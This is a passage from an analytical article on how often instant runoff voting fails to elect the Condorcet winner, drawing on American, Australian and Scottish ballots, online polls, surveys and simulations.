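Montroll had the fewest votes, so IRV eliminated him. Of his ballots, 1,332 went to Kiss and 767 went to Wright. Kiss won the final round by 4,314 to 4,064.

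The pairwise contests went differently:

- Montroll beat Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477. His total is his own 2,554 ballots plus the 1,513 that ranked Wright first and him second.
- Montroll beat Wright by 4,597 to 3,668. His total is the same 2,554 ballots plus the 2,043 that ranked Kiss first and him second.

Montroll was therefore the Condorcet winner, and this was a center squeeze. He was the usual second choice of both rivals' supporters, but he had only 29 percent of first preferences, below the one third that would have guaranteed his election. (His margin over Kiss was smaller than the number of Wright's supporters who ranked neither of them.)

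Wright's supporters could have prevented the result. If 372 of the 1,513 who ranked Montroll second had put him first, Wright would have fallen to last place by one vote, and Montroll would have beaten Kiss, their third choice, in the final round.

Kiss could also have lost if more voters had ranked him first. Graham-Squire and McCune consider 750 of Wright's supporters, of whom 450 ranked only Wright and 300 ranked Kiss second. If all 750 had moved Kiss to first place, IRV would have eliminated Wright instead of Montroll, and Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,927. Voting theorists call this an upward monotonicity paradox.

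Burlington repealed IRV after this election. But plurality rule would have done worse by the pairwise standard, because it would have elected Wright, who had the most first preferences but lost to both Montroll and Kiss head-to-head.

### Alaska, August 2022

Alaska's first IRV election was a special election to fill the US House seat of Don Young, a Republican who had died in office. Two Republicans, Nick Begich and the former governor Sarah Palin, ran against Mary Peltola, a Democrat. The table leaves out write-in candidates.

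| First choice | Next choice Begich | Next choice Palin | Next choice Peltola | No next choice | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Begich | – | 27,070 | 15,478 | 11,262 | 53,810 |
| Palin | 34,078 | – | 3,659 | 21,237 | 58,974 |
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,647 | – | 23,733 | 75,787 |

IRV eliminated Begich. Half of his supporters ranked Palin next, but 29 percent ranked Peltola and 21 percent ranked neither, so Peltola won the final round by 91,265 to 86,044.

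Begich would have beaten either of them alone:

- Against Peltola, he had 53,810 first preferences and 34,078 ballots from Palin's supporters, for a total of 87,888 to Peltola's 79,446.
- Against Palin, he had the same first preferences and 47,407 ballots from Peltola's supporters, for a total of 101,217 to Palin's 63,621.

(Graham-Squire and McCune print these results as 93,052 to 79,558 and 101,229 to 63,621, but their table of ballots adds up to the totals given here. Begich wins both contests either way.)

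IRV eliminated Begich because he had 5,164 fewer first preferences than Palin. If 2,583 of the 34,078 voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second had reversed that order, Palin would have been eliminated instead and Begich would have won. If 5,400 of those voters had stayed home, Palin would also have been eliminated and Begich would have beaten Peltola, giving them their second choice instead of their last.

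Palin was thus a spoiler, a losing candidate whose removal would change the winner, as was Wright in Burlington. Graham-Squire and McCune found only one other election with a spoiler, the Minneapolis race that had no Condorcet winner.

Alaskans voted for the same seat again in November 2022, with the same three candidates and a fourth who got less than 2 percent. Palin again finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich and lost to Peltola in the final round, but this time Peltola was the Condorcet winner. Graham-Squire and McCune attribute her gains mostly to higher turnout. They also note that Palin's supporters had seen Palin lose to Peltola three months earlier, yet few seem to have switched to Begich.

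### The campaign to repeal Alaska's system

Begich won the seat in 2024, beating Peltola in the third round. At the same election, voters narrowly rejected the first attempt to repeal the voting system, which was backed by Republicans. ABC News reported in October 2026 that Begich, Governor Mike Dunleavy and other Republican leaders, with President Trump's support, were calling for repeal in a second vote that November.

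Repeal failed by a wider margin the second time, 54 to 46 percent with all votes counted (Huang 2026, *Results in Alaska’s 2026 ranked choice voting elections*, FairVote).

Neither vote shows what voters thought about Condorcet failures. According to Percival, the 2026 measure would also have brought back party primaries and ended rules on disclosing political donors. Much of the year's controversy was about who could get on the ballot, after a retired teacher named Dan Sullivan qualified for the Senate race against the incumbent of the same name.

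Repeal would not have fixed the problem of August 2022 either. It would have replaced IRV with a general election in which voters choose one candidate, and Peltola would still have won because she led on first preferences. A party primary might have eliminated one of the Republicans beforehand, but not necessarily Palin.

### Two elections with no Condorcet winner

Two elections in Todd and Volić's data had no Condorcet winner. Both were local races in which the leading three candidates formed a cycle.

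In 2021, five candidates ran for the Minneapolis city council in Ward 2. Robin Wonsley Worlobah, Yusra Arab and the incumbent, Cam Gordon, each beat the other two candidates in pairwise contests. Among themselves, they had these ballots:

| First choice | Next choice Worlobah | Next choice Arab | Next choice Gordon | No next choice | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Worlobah | – | 1,088 | 1,299 | 492 | 2,879 |
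| Arab | 756 | – | 908 | 1,572 | 3,236 |
| Gordon | 1,177 | 801 | – | 822 | 2,800 |

IRV eliminated Gordon, who was 79 votes behind Worlobah, and Worlobah then beat Arab by 4,056 to 4,037. But Gordon would have beaten Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635, and Arab would have beaten Gordon by 4,324 to 4,099.

The other cycle was in the 2022 Oakland school board election in District 4, which had only three candidates. Election officials first declared Nick Resnick the winner, then found an error in how they had counted the ballots. The corrected count eliminated Pecolia Manigo first and elected Mike Hutchinson.

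| Election | IRV winner against runner-up | Runner-up against third place | Third place against IRV winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis Ward 2, 2021 | Worlobah beat Arab by 19 | Arab beat Gordon by 225 | Gordon beat Worlobah by 73 |
| Oakland District 4, 2022 | Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 | Resnick beat Manigo by 557 | Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46 |

Sources differ slightly on two of these margins. Todd and Volić report that Worlobah beat Arab by 15 votes, and Oakland's election officials announced a margin of 256 votes for Hutchinson.

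These elections aren't Condorcet failures, but a small change in the ballots could have given either one a Condorcet winner. Whether IRV would then have elected that candidate depends on which contest changed. If Arab had beaten Worlobah, which would have taken ten voters switching the order of the two, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner and would have won under IRV. If Worlobah had beaten Gordon, which would have taken 37 such voters, Worlobah would have been the Condorcet winner and would have won under IRV. If Gordon had beaten Arab, which would have taken 113, Gordon would have been the Condorcet winner, but IRV would still have eliminated Gordon.

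Oakland's result has the same pattern. The smallest change that would have produced a Condorcet winner was for 24 voters to rank Hutchinson above Manigo, which would have made Hutchinson both the Condorcet winner and the IRV winner. A failure would have required 279 voters to rank Manigo above Resnick. Both races were therefore closer to successes for IRV than to failures.

A Condorcet method might not have changed either winner. According to Todd and Volić, three established ones (minimax, ranked pairs and the Schulze method) all elect Worlobah and Hutchinson, as IRV did. But the Minneapolis result depends on how one measures a defeat. Worlobah's only defeat was to a candidate with 3,708 votes, and Arab's was to one with 4,056, so Worlobah's defeat was smaller when measured by the opponent's votes. Arab's was smaller when measured by margin (19 votes, against 73 for Worlobah), and minimax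 would then elect Arab. Todd and Volić's own method also elects Arab.

### Elections since 2022

The repository that Todd and Volić used covers elections up to 2024, and every one after 2022 had a Condorcet winner. Volić, who had analyzed more than 1,000 American ranked-choice elections, told ABC News in October 2026 that spoilers like the one in Alaska are "very rare".

For 2025 and 2026, the published results mostly give each candidate's total in each round, which is enough to identify the Condorcet winner in only some races.

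In New York's 2025 Democratic primary for mayor, Zohran Mamdani beat Andrew Cuomo by more than 130,000 votes in the final round. Mamdani would therefore have won a pairwise contest with Cuomo, but the final round did not compare Mamdani with Brad Lander, whom IRV had eliminated earlier. Mamdani and Lander had endorsed each other, and most of the votes transferred from Lander went to Mamdani. We would need to know how Cuomo's supporters ranked Mamdani and Lander to tell whether Lander would have beaten Mamdani.

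The winners of Alaska's two biggest races in November 2026 were both Condorcet winners, because each received a majority of first choices. Mary Peltola won a US Senate seat with 50.1 percent (Gooding, 2026, *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*), and Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins won the governorship with 51 percent.

Begich kept his House seat without a first-round majority, and he was almost certainly the Condorcet winner. He had 47.5 percent of first choices to 41.7 percent for Bill Hill, an independent, and beat Hill in the final round by 51.35 to 48.65 percent. To beat Begich head-to-head, either of the two minor candidates would have had to rank above him on more than 47.5 percent of all ballots, or nine in ten of those that didn't rank Begich first, including the ballots that ranked Hill first.

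In a much closer race for the Alaska state legislature, Doug Massie beat the incumbent, Kevin McCabe, by three votes in the final round, and McCabe asked for a recount, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Alaska Division of Elections certifies 2026 election results* (2026). In a Condorcet failure, the Condorcet winner is eliminated before the final round, so a close final round is not evidence of one.

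Paul LePage beat Matt Dunlap after a ranked-choice count in Maine's 2nd Congressional District, according to FairVote's *Ranked choice voting confirms LePage win in Maine 2nd District* (Hutchinson, 2026). This again shows only which of the two finalists beat the other.

Washington, DC, used ranked-choice voting in a general election for the first time in November 2026. *Results from Washington, DC's ranked choice voting general election* (Reisman 2026) reports preliminary results in which the new mayor and congressional delegate both had first-round majorities. Five races for neighborhood commissions, whose members each represent about 2,000 residents, went past the first round. In one of them, Daniel Aboagye won with 30 percent of first choices and 50 percent in the final round. With first choices spread that widely, a Condorcet winner could have been eliminated early, and only the full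 rankings would show whether that happened. The at-large council race also went to a ranked-choice count, but it filled two seats, so it isn't a test of single-winner IRV.

Some local results allow a closer check. Hutchinson (2026), in *Ranked choice voting delivers better city elections*, gives early totals for the chair of Multnomah County, Oregon:

| Candidate | First round | Final round |
|---|---:|---:|
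| Shannon Singleton | 101,878 | 115,854 |
| Julia Brim-Edwards | 69,424 | 90,130 |
| Sharon Meieran | 44,860 | – |

With three main candidates, instant runoff could have failed to elect the Condorcet winner only if that winner was Meieran, who came last. She had 57,018 fewer first choices than Singleton. Setting aside a few hundred write-in ballots, she could have beaten Singleton head to head only if at least 82 percent of Brim-Edwards's supporters ranked Meieran above Singleton. That is possible, but those supporters would have had to be unusually united. Meieran would also have had to beat Brim-Edwards.

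In the early count for a seat on the same county's commission, a failure to elect the Condorcet winner is harder to rule out. Serena Cruz led the seven candidates in first choices and stayed ahead until IRV eliminated Nathan Ong Norris, who was then third. Most of Ong Norris's ballots went to Bri Williams, who overtook Cruz. Williams and Ong Norris shared several endorsements, so Williams's supporters may well have preferred Ong Norris to Cruz. If they did, and if enough of Cruz's supporters preferred Ong Norris to Williams, then Ong Norris could have beaten each finalist head to head.

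Researchers can resolve cases like these wherever officials release the full rankings. Alaska's Division of Elections began posting its ballot records on election night in 2026, and FairVote used them to run unofficial final rounds for the Senate and governor's races. Researchers can use the same records to compute the result of every pairwise contest in the House race.

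## Evidence from Australia, Scotland, surveys and online polls

Most of the American elections that went past the first round took place in a few cities. Australia and Scotland add about 1,400 elections, many of them contests between established parties. Researchers have also studied online polls and opinion surveys. Some of these studies test only whether a Condorcet winner exists, and most of the Scottish ballots come from elections that didn't use instant runoff voting.

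### Australian elections

Nicholas Stephanopoulos, a law professor, collected ballots from almost 200 foreign IRV races for a 2024 article, which he summarized on Election Law Blog. He found that a Condorcet winner almost always existed and that IRV almost always elected that candidate.

Todd and Volić credit Stephanopoulos with a larger set of 328 Australian elections, all of which had a Condorcet winner. The set covers New South Wales mayoral elections in 2021 and state legislative elections from 2015 to 2023, and Victorian state legislative elections from 2018 to 2022. He may have added elections after writing the article, or the article may have left some out, such as those with a first-round majority. Leaving those out would make his result more impressive, because IRV always elects the Condorcet winner when a candidate has a first-round majority.

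McCune and Wilson count 325 elections in the larger set and call them primarily local, while Todd and Volić's list suggests that most were for state seats. The average of 48,475 voters per election supports Todd and Volić, since a state district in New South Wales has about 50,000 voters.

Blom, Stuckey and colleagues (2023) separately checked some of the same seats. In *Risk-Limiting Audits for Condorcet Elections*, they tested auditing methods on results from the 2015 and 2019 elections to the New South Wales lower house. Every contest they considered had a Condorcet winner, and IRV elected that candidate each time.

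Two full elections for the 93-seat house make 186 contests. With no failures in 186, the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from zero to 2.0 percent. The upper limit would be higher for seats where no candidate won a first-round majority, since there are fewer of them.

Australian ballots differ from American ones in ways that could affect these results. Parties hand out cards recommending a full ranking, so supporters of the same party may rank the other candidates more similarly than American voters do. Victoria requires voters to rank every candidate for its lower house, but New South Wales lets them rank only some of them.

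### Two close calls in Lismore

IRV came close to failing in Lismore, a district in northern New South Wales. In both 2015 and 2019, the last three candidates were from the conservative Nationals, the Greens and Country Labor, the name Labor used in rural areas. Blom and colleagues give their votes at that stage:

| Year | Nationals | Greens | Country Labor | Final round |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
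| 2015 | 20,567 | 12,771 | 12,357 | Nationals beat Greens, 21,660 to 19,310 |
| 2019 | 20,094 | 12,500 | 12,860 | Country Labor beat Nationals, 21,862 to 20,712 |

In 2015, IRV eliminated the Labor candidate, who would have lost to the Nationals candidate by only 186 votes head-to-head. If 94 Greens supporters who ranked the Nationals above Labor had reversed the two, Labor would have won that matchup. The IRV count would have been the same, because it never used the lower rankings on the Greens' ballots. If Labor also beat the Greens head-to-head, this would have been a Condorcet failure. Otherwise, the three candidates would have formed a cycle.

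The 2019 election came closer to a clear failure. Labor was the Condorcet winner but finished only 360 votes ahead of the Greens in the three-candidate round. If 181 Labor voters had ranked the Greens first, IRV would have eliminated Labor instead of the Greens. Labor would still have been the Condorcet winner, because those voters would still have preferred it to the Nationals, and its head-to-head lead over the Greens was too large for the change to reverse.

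In Lismore, Labor sits between a larger party on its right and a similarly sized one on its left, which creates the conditions for a center squeeze. The absence of failures in New South Wales therefore doesn't mean its party system rules them out.

The 2015 count also shows how common truncation can be in Australia. Of Labor's 12,357 ballots, 6,539 moved to the Greens and 1,093 to the Nationals. The other 4,725, or 38 percent, ranked neither.

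Blom and colleagues struggled to find elections without a Condorcet winner. Four of their examples came from the 2021 local elections in New South Wales, in Byron, Leeton, Parkes and Yass Valley. All four had originally used the single transferable vote (STV), a method related to IRV that can fill several seats. Byron had 32 candidates, and there was no Condorcet winner among the leading four.

### Scottish council elections

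The largest set of political ballots comes from Scotland's local council elections. Todd and Volić examined 1,070 elections, including almost every council election from 2012, 2017 and 2022, and found a Condorcet winner in 1,056 of them, or 98.7 percent.

Most of these elections also used STV. To win a seat, a candidate must reach a quota, which Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, give as:

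quota = ⌊n ÷ (k + 1)⌋ + 1

Here n is the number of voters, k is the number of seats, and the brackets mean rounding down. The quota is just over a quarter of the votes for three seats and just over a fifth for four. A candidate's votes above the quota transfer to the voters' next choices. If no candidate reaches the quota, STV eliminates the one with the fewest votes, as IRV does. With one seat, the quota is a simple majority and STV is the same as IRV.

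According to McCune and Wilson, most Scottish elections filled three or four seats. *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections* (2024) uses only 30 single-winner contests from Scotland. For nearly all other Scottish elections, researchers find an "IRV winner" by recounting STV ballots as if there were only one seat.

A recount cannot show how the election would have gone under IRV, because parties would have nominated different candidates. A party hoping for two seats often runs two candidates, who split its first preferences. This invented example has 100 voters, with candidates P1 and P2 from the same party:

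| Ballots | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | P1 | P2 | Q | R |
| 19 | P2 | P1 | Q | R |
| 35 | Q | P2 | P1 | R |
| 25 | R | P2 | P1 | Q |

P2 is the Condorcet winner, beating P1 by 79 to 21, Q by 65 to 35 and R by 75 to 25. IRV eliminates P2 first, then R, and P1 beats Q by 65 to 35. This is a Condorcet failure, but P1 and P2 come from the same party. P2 would have started with 40 first preferences and won if the party had nominated no one else.

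To reduce this problem, McCune and Wilson also use a version of the Scottish data that keeps one candidate per party, chosen by Borda score, and deletes the others from every ballot. Wellesley College's *Studying RCV methods with real election data* lists eight ways to reduce each party to one candidate. Some keep the same candidate on every ballot, while others let each ballot keep a different one, such as the party's first-listed candidate on that ballot. Methods of the second kind come closer to measuring support for a party than for any one candidate.

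Cycles are also less of a problem when there are several seats. In 2022, eight candidates ran for three seats in West Garioch, a ward in Aberdeenshire. According to Todd and Volić, Moray Grant, Sam Payne and Hazel Smith each beat the other five candidates but formed a cycle among themselves. The margins within the cycle were 9, 14 and 70 votes. All three won seats under STV, so there was no need to decide which of them should finish first.

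Scottish elections had cycles more often than Australian ones. At the Scottish rate of 1.3 percent, about four of the 328 Australian elections would have lacked a Condorcet winner, but none did. One likely reason is that the Scottish elections were smaller, averaging 5,125 voters, about a tenth of the Australian average. Pairwise contests in small electorates are more often close enough for a few ballots to create a cycle. The Scottish elections also had slightly more candidates, averaging seven compared with six in Australia.

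Truncation probably has the opposite effect. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023) reports a very high rate of truncated ballots and suggests that truncation makes anomalies less frequent than in theoretical work, which assumes complete ballots. In a multi-seat race, a voter may rank only one party's candidates and express no preference among the rest.

Despite these problems, the Scottish ballots are a demanding test in one respect, because Wellesley College counts only 13 first-round majorities among 1,128 elections. IRV could therefore have failed to elect the Condorcet winner in nearly all the others that had one.

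### How often the rules agree across the three countries

In a study conducted in 2024 and 2025, the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy used these ballots along with others, about 4,000 real elections in all. About 2,000 were political elections from the United States, Australia and Scotland. The researchers compared IRV with Condorcet methods, plurality, runoffs, Bucklin and several versions of the Borda count. IRV and Condorcet methods performed best overall and agreed on the winner "an overwhelming amount of the time".

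Flanigan and Volić report that IRV and Condorcet methods chose the same winner more than 99 percent of the time in a database of about 3,000 IRV and STV elections from the same three countries.

This figure isn't quite IRV's Condorcet efficiency, because it includes elections without a Condorcet winner, in which IRV may or may not agree with a Condorcet method's choice. Such elections made up only 16 of the 1,936 political elections (0.8 percent) in Todd and Volić's data, but disagreements are so rare that even this small share matters. Some of the disagreements may come from cycles rather than from IRV failing to elect a Condorcet winner.

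The overall rate also sets a rough lower limit for each country. Agreement in more than 99 percent of 3,000 elections means fewer than 30 disagreements. The table uses Wellesley College's counts of elections, and each row assumes that all 30 disagreements occurred in that country.

| Country | Elections | Lowest possible agreement rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scotland | 1,128 | 97% |
| United States | 567 | 95% |
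| Australia | 327 | 91% |

The true rates are probably much higher than these limits, since the disagreements can't all have occurred in each of the three countries. Australia's limit is lowest only because it has the fewest elections. The New South Wales results give a better idea of Australia's record.

The studies behind these figures are not independent. Volić directs the institute and co-wrote both *BallotRank* and the survey with Flanigan. McCune helped assemble the Scottish ballots, and the Australian ones come largely from Stephanopoulos. Many of the same elections therefore appear in several papers, so agreement between the papers mostly confirms the calculations.

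The institute supplemented the real ballots with synthetic elections based on the Cooperative Election Study, the survey of American voters described earlier. *Why Mathematicians Love Ranked Choice Voting* (McCormick, 2025) puts the number of synthetic elections at more than 60 million. The institute says these elections could make Condorcet methods appear slightly better than IRV.

The institute concludes that the choice between IRV and a Condorcet method would make little practical difference, and prefers IRV for logistical reasons. The real elections support the first conclusion only if the ballots would be the same under either rule. Flanigan and Volić accept the criticism that voters and candidates might behave differently under another rule. This criticism applies more strongly to the Scottish recounts, where both the IRV and Condorcet results are hypothetical, than to the Australian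 and US elections, where the IRV result is real.

### Online polls

Condorcet winners are much less common in online polls. Todd and Volić examined 22,309 polls from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website where anyone can set up a ranked vote, and 16,425 of them, or 73.6 percent, had a Condorcet winner.

| Data | Polls or elections | With a Condorcet winner | Average options | Average voters |
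|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% | 9 | 33 |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 98.7% | 7 | 5,125 |
| Australian elections | 328 | 100% | 6 | 48,475 |

The averages for online polls cover only those with a Condorcet winner.

Small electorates probably explain much of the difference, because a single tie can leave a poll without a Condorcet winner. If ten voters choose at random between two options, they tie 25 percent of the time. With 300 voters, the chance is under 5 percent. Small groups also produce more cycles by chance.

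Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, found a similar pattern in its nonpolitical polls. According to Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*, 83 percent of the polls with at least 10 votes had a Condorcet winner, compared with 98.8 percent of those with at least 300. The larger polls may differ in other ways, such as having a clearer favorite.

If voters ranked options at random, an assumption called impartial culture, even a large electorate would have a Condorcet winner only 82.5 percent of the time with four candidates, and less often with more. The figure for the larger polls is higher, so their voters must share enough opinions to make one option a consistent winner, even when the question isn't political.

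One objection to recounting IRV ballots is that voters might have ranked differently under a Condorcet method. It also doesn't apply to the polls, because the service picks winners by Condorcet methods and its users know this. But they rarely choose between parties or candidates with campaigns behind them, so their behavior may be a poor guide to a public election under a Condorcet method.

These percentages don't measure how often IRV elects the Condorcet winner in polls that have one. Todd and Volić used the polls to test their own method, BallotRank.

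A poll with more options than voters would be a difficult case for IRV. With ten voters and 50 options, at least 40 options have no first preferences. One of them could be near the top of every ranking and beat all the others pairwise, yet IRV would eliminate it before any option that even one voter ranked first.

Public elections have far more voters than candidates, so this extreme case says little about how often IRV fails in them.

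### National surveys

Researchers can use surveys to look for Condorcet winners in countries that don't use ranked ballots. One analysis covered 253 national elections, both parliamentary and presidential, in 59 countries. It used data from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, an international project that surveys voters after elections. The researchers reconstructed a complete ranking for each respondent from their answers, then compared the options in pairs. They found virtually no robust cycles.

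The surveys are useful because the American, Australian and Scottish ballots all come from places that had already adopted some form of ranked voting. Cycles might have been rare there because of the parties, the candidates or the way voters fill in ranked ballots. The surveys cover many more political systems, and their complete rankings rule out truncation as an explanation.

The surveys cover only a sample of the electorate, so a close pairwise contest may go the other way among all voters. Respondents might also rank the options differently on a real ballot, where the ranking affects who wins.

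The analysis tests whether a Condorcet winner exists, not whether IRV would elect one. A country could have a Condorcet winner at every election, and IRV could still often fail to elect that candidate if rivals on either side usually had more first-preference votes. Darlington's simulations showed this pattern, with few cycles but many Condorcet failures when there were many candidates.

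## Why simulations predict more failures than real ballots show

IRV's failure rate was 15 percent in Darlington's simulations with three candidates and a single issue. In the American elections that Graham-Squire and McCune studied, the rate was 1.1 percent, even though they left out races with a first-round majority, where IRV cannot fail. According to *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025), the impartial anonymous culture model also typically produces spoilers and monotonicity paradoxes much more often than real elections do.

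One likely reason is that few real elections have three strong candidates, and the evidence that such races are rare is fairly good. Missing rankings may also hide some failures, though the evidence for this is indirect. Candidates who expect to lose under IRV may never run, but the effect of this is mostly conjecture.

### Two factors behind the failure rate

A Condorcet failure usually needs at least three candidates in contention, meaning that each has a realistic chance of winning. IRV must then eliminate the Condorcet winner before the final round. The failure rate is therefore roughly a product:

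failure rate = (share of elections with three or more contenders) × (share of those in which IRV eliminates the Condorcet winner)

The formula does not count failures in two-way races, which are possible but unlikely. If first preferences split 48, 47 and 5 percent, the last-place candidate would be the Condorcet winner only if more than 90 percent of each rival's supporters ranked that candidate second.

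These invented figures show how the two factors combine:

| Setting | Three or more contenders | Condorcet winner eliminated in those races | Failure rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulation | 100% | 15% | 15% |
| City 1 | 10% | 15% | 1.5% |
| City 2 | 100% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| City 3 | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |

The three cities have had the same failure rate, but their future rates could differ. If every election in City 1 had three contenders, its failure rate would rise to 15 percent. City 2's rate would stay the same because its elections always have three contenders already. A low failure rate in the past is therefore a poor guide to the future if the number of serious candidates is changing.

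### How often three candidates are in contention

Most simulations generate all the candidates in the same way, so none is clearly too weak to win. Real candidates differ more in strength. McCune and Wilson note that real elections rarely have more than three viable candidates. McCune and colleagues add that when five run, IRV usually eliminates a very weak fifth candidate first, and the race then resembles one with three or four.

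*Simpler Than You Think* (2026) measures the margin of victory in 106 single-winner elections: 54 New York City primaries in 2021 and 52 Alaskan elections in 2024. It defines the margin as the smallest number of added ballots that would change the winner, as a percentage of ballots cast. Its figures imply average margins of about 20 percent in New York and 16 percent in Alaska.

The paper also identifies each candidate who could have won if voters had completed every exhausted ballot in that candidate's favor. The third-placed candidate could have won in four of the New York primaries and in none of the Alaskan elections. This only roughly measures three-way contention, because it depends on how many ballots were exhausted as well as how close the candidates were. But if 4 in 106 were the true share of elections with three-way contention, a 15 percent chance of eliminating the Condorcet winner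 in those elections would produce failures in 0.6 percent of all elections. That is close to the 0.4 percent in Todd and Volić's data, if Burlington and Alaska are the only failures there.

The Burlington and Alaska elections each had three strong candidates. In both, the Condorcet winner came third with about 29 percent of the first preferences among the leading three. McCune and Wilson report another failure, which they interpret as a center squeeze, in the 2021 mayoral election in Hunters Hill, New South Wales.

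Failures are more common in a set of real ballots with more contenders. Dickerson, Martin and McCune (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation*, recounted 1,171 elections in which no candidate won a first-round majority, treating each as if it had filled one seat. But 1,039 of these elections, nearly all of them in Scotland, actually filled several seats, and such elections tend to be very close when recounted this way. The paper's figures imply that IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner in 59 of the 1,158 elections that had one, or 5.1 percent.

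Some of these failures probably involve candidates from one party splitting its first preferences. The figure is also hard to reconcile with Flanigan and Volić's database, in which IRV and Condorcet methods disagree fewer than 30 times. The two databases probably share most of their Scottish ballots, so the gap may come from how the ballots were processed. For example, one database may include only one candidate per party.

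The second factor, how often IRV eliminates the Condorcet winner in a three-way race, is harder to measure because these studies don't count three-way races directly. This rate may also be lower in real elections than in many simulations, since real candidates may be more widely spread or differ on more issues, but this is conjecture.

### Close elections and disagreement between rules

How often instant runoff fails to elect the Condorcet winner depends on how close the race is as well as on the number of contenders. Under impartial culture with a large electorate, all the candidates are nearly tied, so small differences between counting rules can change the winner.

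*Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections*, a Temple University study by Calia, Conigliari and colleagues, examines 521 real single-seat elections for this effect, 452 of them political and 69 from trade unions and similar organizations. It compares the Condorcet winner with the winners under IRV, plurality, the Borda count and Baldwin's method, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score. All the methods agreed in 85.4 percent of the elections.

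IRV elected the Condorcet winner in 98.4 percent of the elections that had one, which implies about eight failures. This 1.6 percent failure rate is higher than in most of the American counts, but the data also include European and trade union elections.

Calia and colleagues measured the closeness of 430 elections by the gap between the two highest Borda scores. IRV and Baldwin's method chose different winners in 25 of them (5.8 percent), and most of those 25 were among the closest. In all 25, the runner-up's Borda score was at least half the leader's.

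This is good evidence that rules disagree more in close elections, but weaker evidence about Condorcet failures. Baldwin always elects the Condorcet winner when ballots are complete, but not always when some are truncated. In the American Psychological Association's 2007 presidential election, the Condorcet winner, James Bray, won under IRV. Baldwin and Borda would both have elected a rival whose Borda score was 0.24 percent higher than his. Some of the 25 disagreements may therefore be cases where Baldwin, rather than IRV, failed to elect the Condorcet winner.

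The trade union elections had fewer voters, and the rules generally disagreed more often:

| Agreement with IRV | Political elections | Union and similar elections |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plurality | 93.1% | 79.7% |
| Borda | 95.1% | 84.1% |
| Baldwin | 93.4% | 81.2% |
| Condorcet winner, where one exists | 98.4% | 98.5% |

Calia and colleagues suspect that the political set contains more lopsided races than the union set. One was Hawaii's 2020 Democratic presidential primary, which Joe Biden won after his last rival had withdrawn. But IRV elected the Condorcet winner equally often in both sets. Only 66 union elections had a Condorcet winner, and IRV failed to elect that winner in one of them, so chance could easily hide a difference.

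### Exhausted ballots and limits on rankings

Counts of real failures depend on the rankings voters record. In 430 elections, Calia and colleagues found that 41.8 percent of voters ranked only one candidate and 26.4 percent filled every available ranking. If all voters ranked only one candidate, every rule in the study would choose the same winner. The team therefore conjectures, but has not proved, that the rules disagree more often when fewer voters rank only one candidate.

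Some voters leave candidates out because the ballot has too few rankings. A limit is binding when it forces voters to leave at least two candidates unranked. Three rankings are enough for four candidates, because the one left out is effectively fourth. Graham-Squire and McCune counted how often the winner of the final round had less than a majority of all ballots cast:

| Type of election | Elections | Winner lacked a majority of all ballots | Winner's average share in those cases |
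|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Binding limit | 72 | 57 (79%) | 43.9% |
| No binding limit | 110 | 38 (35%) | 47.7% |
| All | 182 | 95 (52%) | – |

The lowest share was 24.3 percent, in a 2010 race for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the limit, because elections with binding limits also tend to have more candidates. The 38 cases without a binding limit show that voluntary truncation is often enough by itself to keep the winner below a majority.

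A winner falls short of a majority of all ballots cast when the exhausted ballots outnumber the winner's lead. The voters who cast those ballots could have reversed the final round only if enough of them preferred the runner-up. *Simpler Than You Think* estimates that completing the exhausted ballots would probably have changed the outcome in three of 110 elections, which include the 106 already described and four multi-seat races in Portland, Oregon.

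One of the three was New York's 2021 Democratic primary for mayor. Eric Adams beat Kathryn Garcia by 7,197 votes, and more than 140,000 ballots were exhausted. When the paper's model filled in these ballots based on fuller ballots with the same first choice, Garcia probably won. The city's limit of five rankings did not cause the exhaustion, since many voters had used fewer than five.

The added rankings would have made Garcia the IRV winner, but they would also have meant that Adams could not have been the Condorcet winner, so this would not by itself have been a Condorcet failure. So missing rankings can change who wins without changing how often IRV and a Condorcet method agree.

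Dickerson and colleagues tested ranking limits more directly by deleting the lower rankings from real ballots. They then checked whether IRV still elected the candidate who was the Condorcet winner on the original ballots.

| Rankings kept | IRV winner unchanged | IRV elects the original Condorcet winner |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 76.1% | 77.2% |
| 2 | 89.7% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | 98.4% |
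| 5 | 99.7% | 98.8% |

The last column excludes elections in which IRV missed the Condorcet winner under every limit, so it overstates IRV's Condorcet efficiency. The column does show that a limit of three or more seldom matters if voters' top choices stay the same. But they might not, because a voter with only three rankings may use one on a strong candidate instead of a preferred candidate with little chance. The ballots can't show how common this is, because nobody knows how the same people would have voted without a limit.

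### How missing rankings can hide a failure

An invented election from Dickerson and colleagues has four candidates and 500 ballots:

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---:|---|
| 57 | A, B |
| 26 | A, D |
| 51 | A, D, C, B |
| 137 | B, C, A |
| 2 | B, C, D |
| 38 | C, A, D |
| 16 | C, B, D |
| 53 | C, D, A, B |
| 72 | D, A, B |
| 15 | D, A, C, B |
| 33 | D, B, A, C |

On these ballots, A beats B by 312 to 188, C by 254 to 246 and D by 309 to 191. A is the Condorcet winner and also wins under IRV. Limiting the number of rankings changes both results:

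| Rankings allowed | Condorcet winner on the ballots | IRV winner |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | B | B |
| 2 | None | D |
| 3 or 4 | A | A |

With two rankings, A loses to C by 246 to 221 and to D by 173 to 172. Every other candidate also loses at least one contest, so there is no Condorcet winner. With one ranking, B beats everyone because B has the most first preferences.

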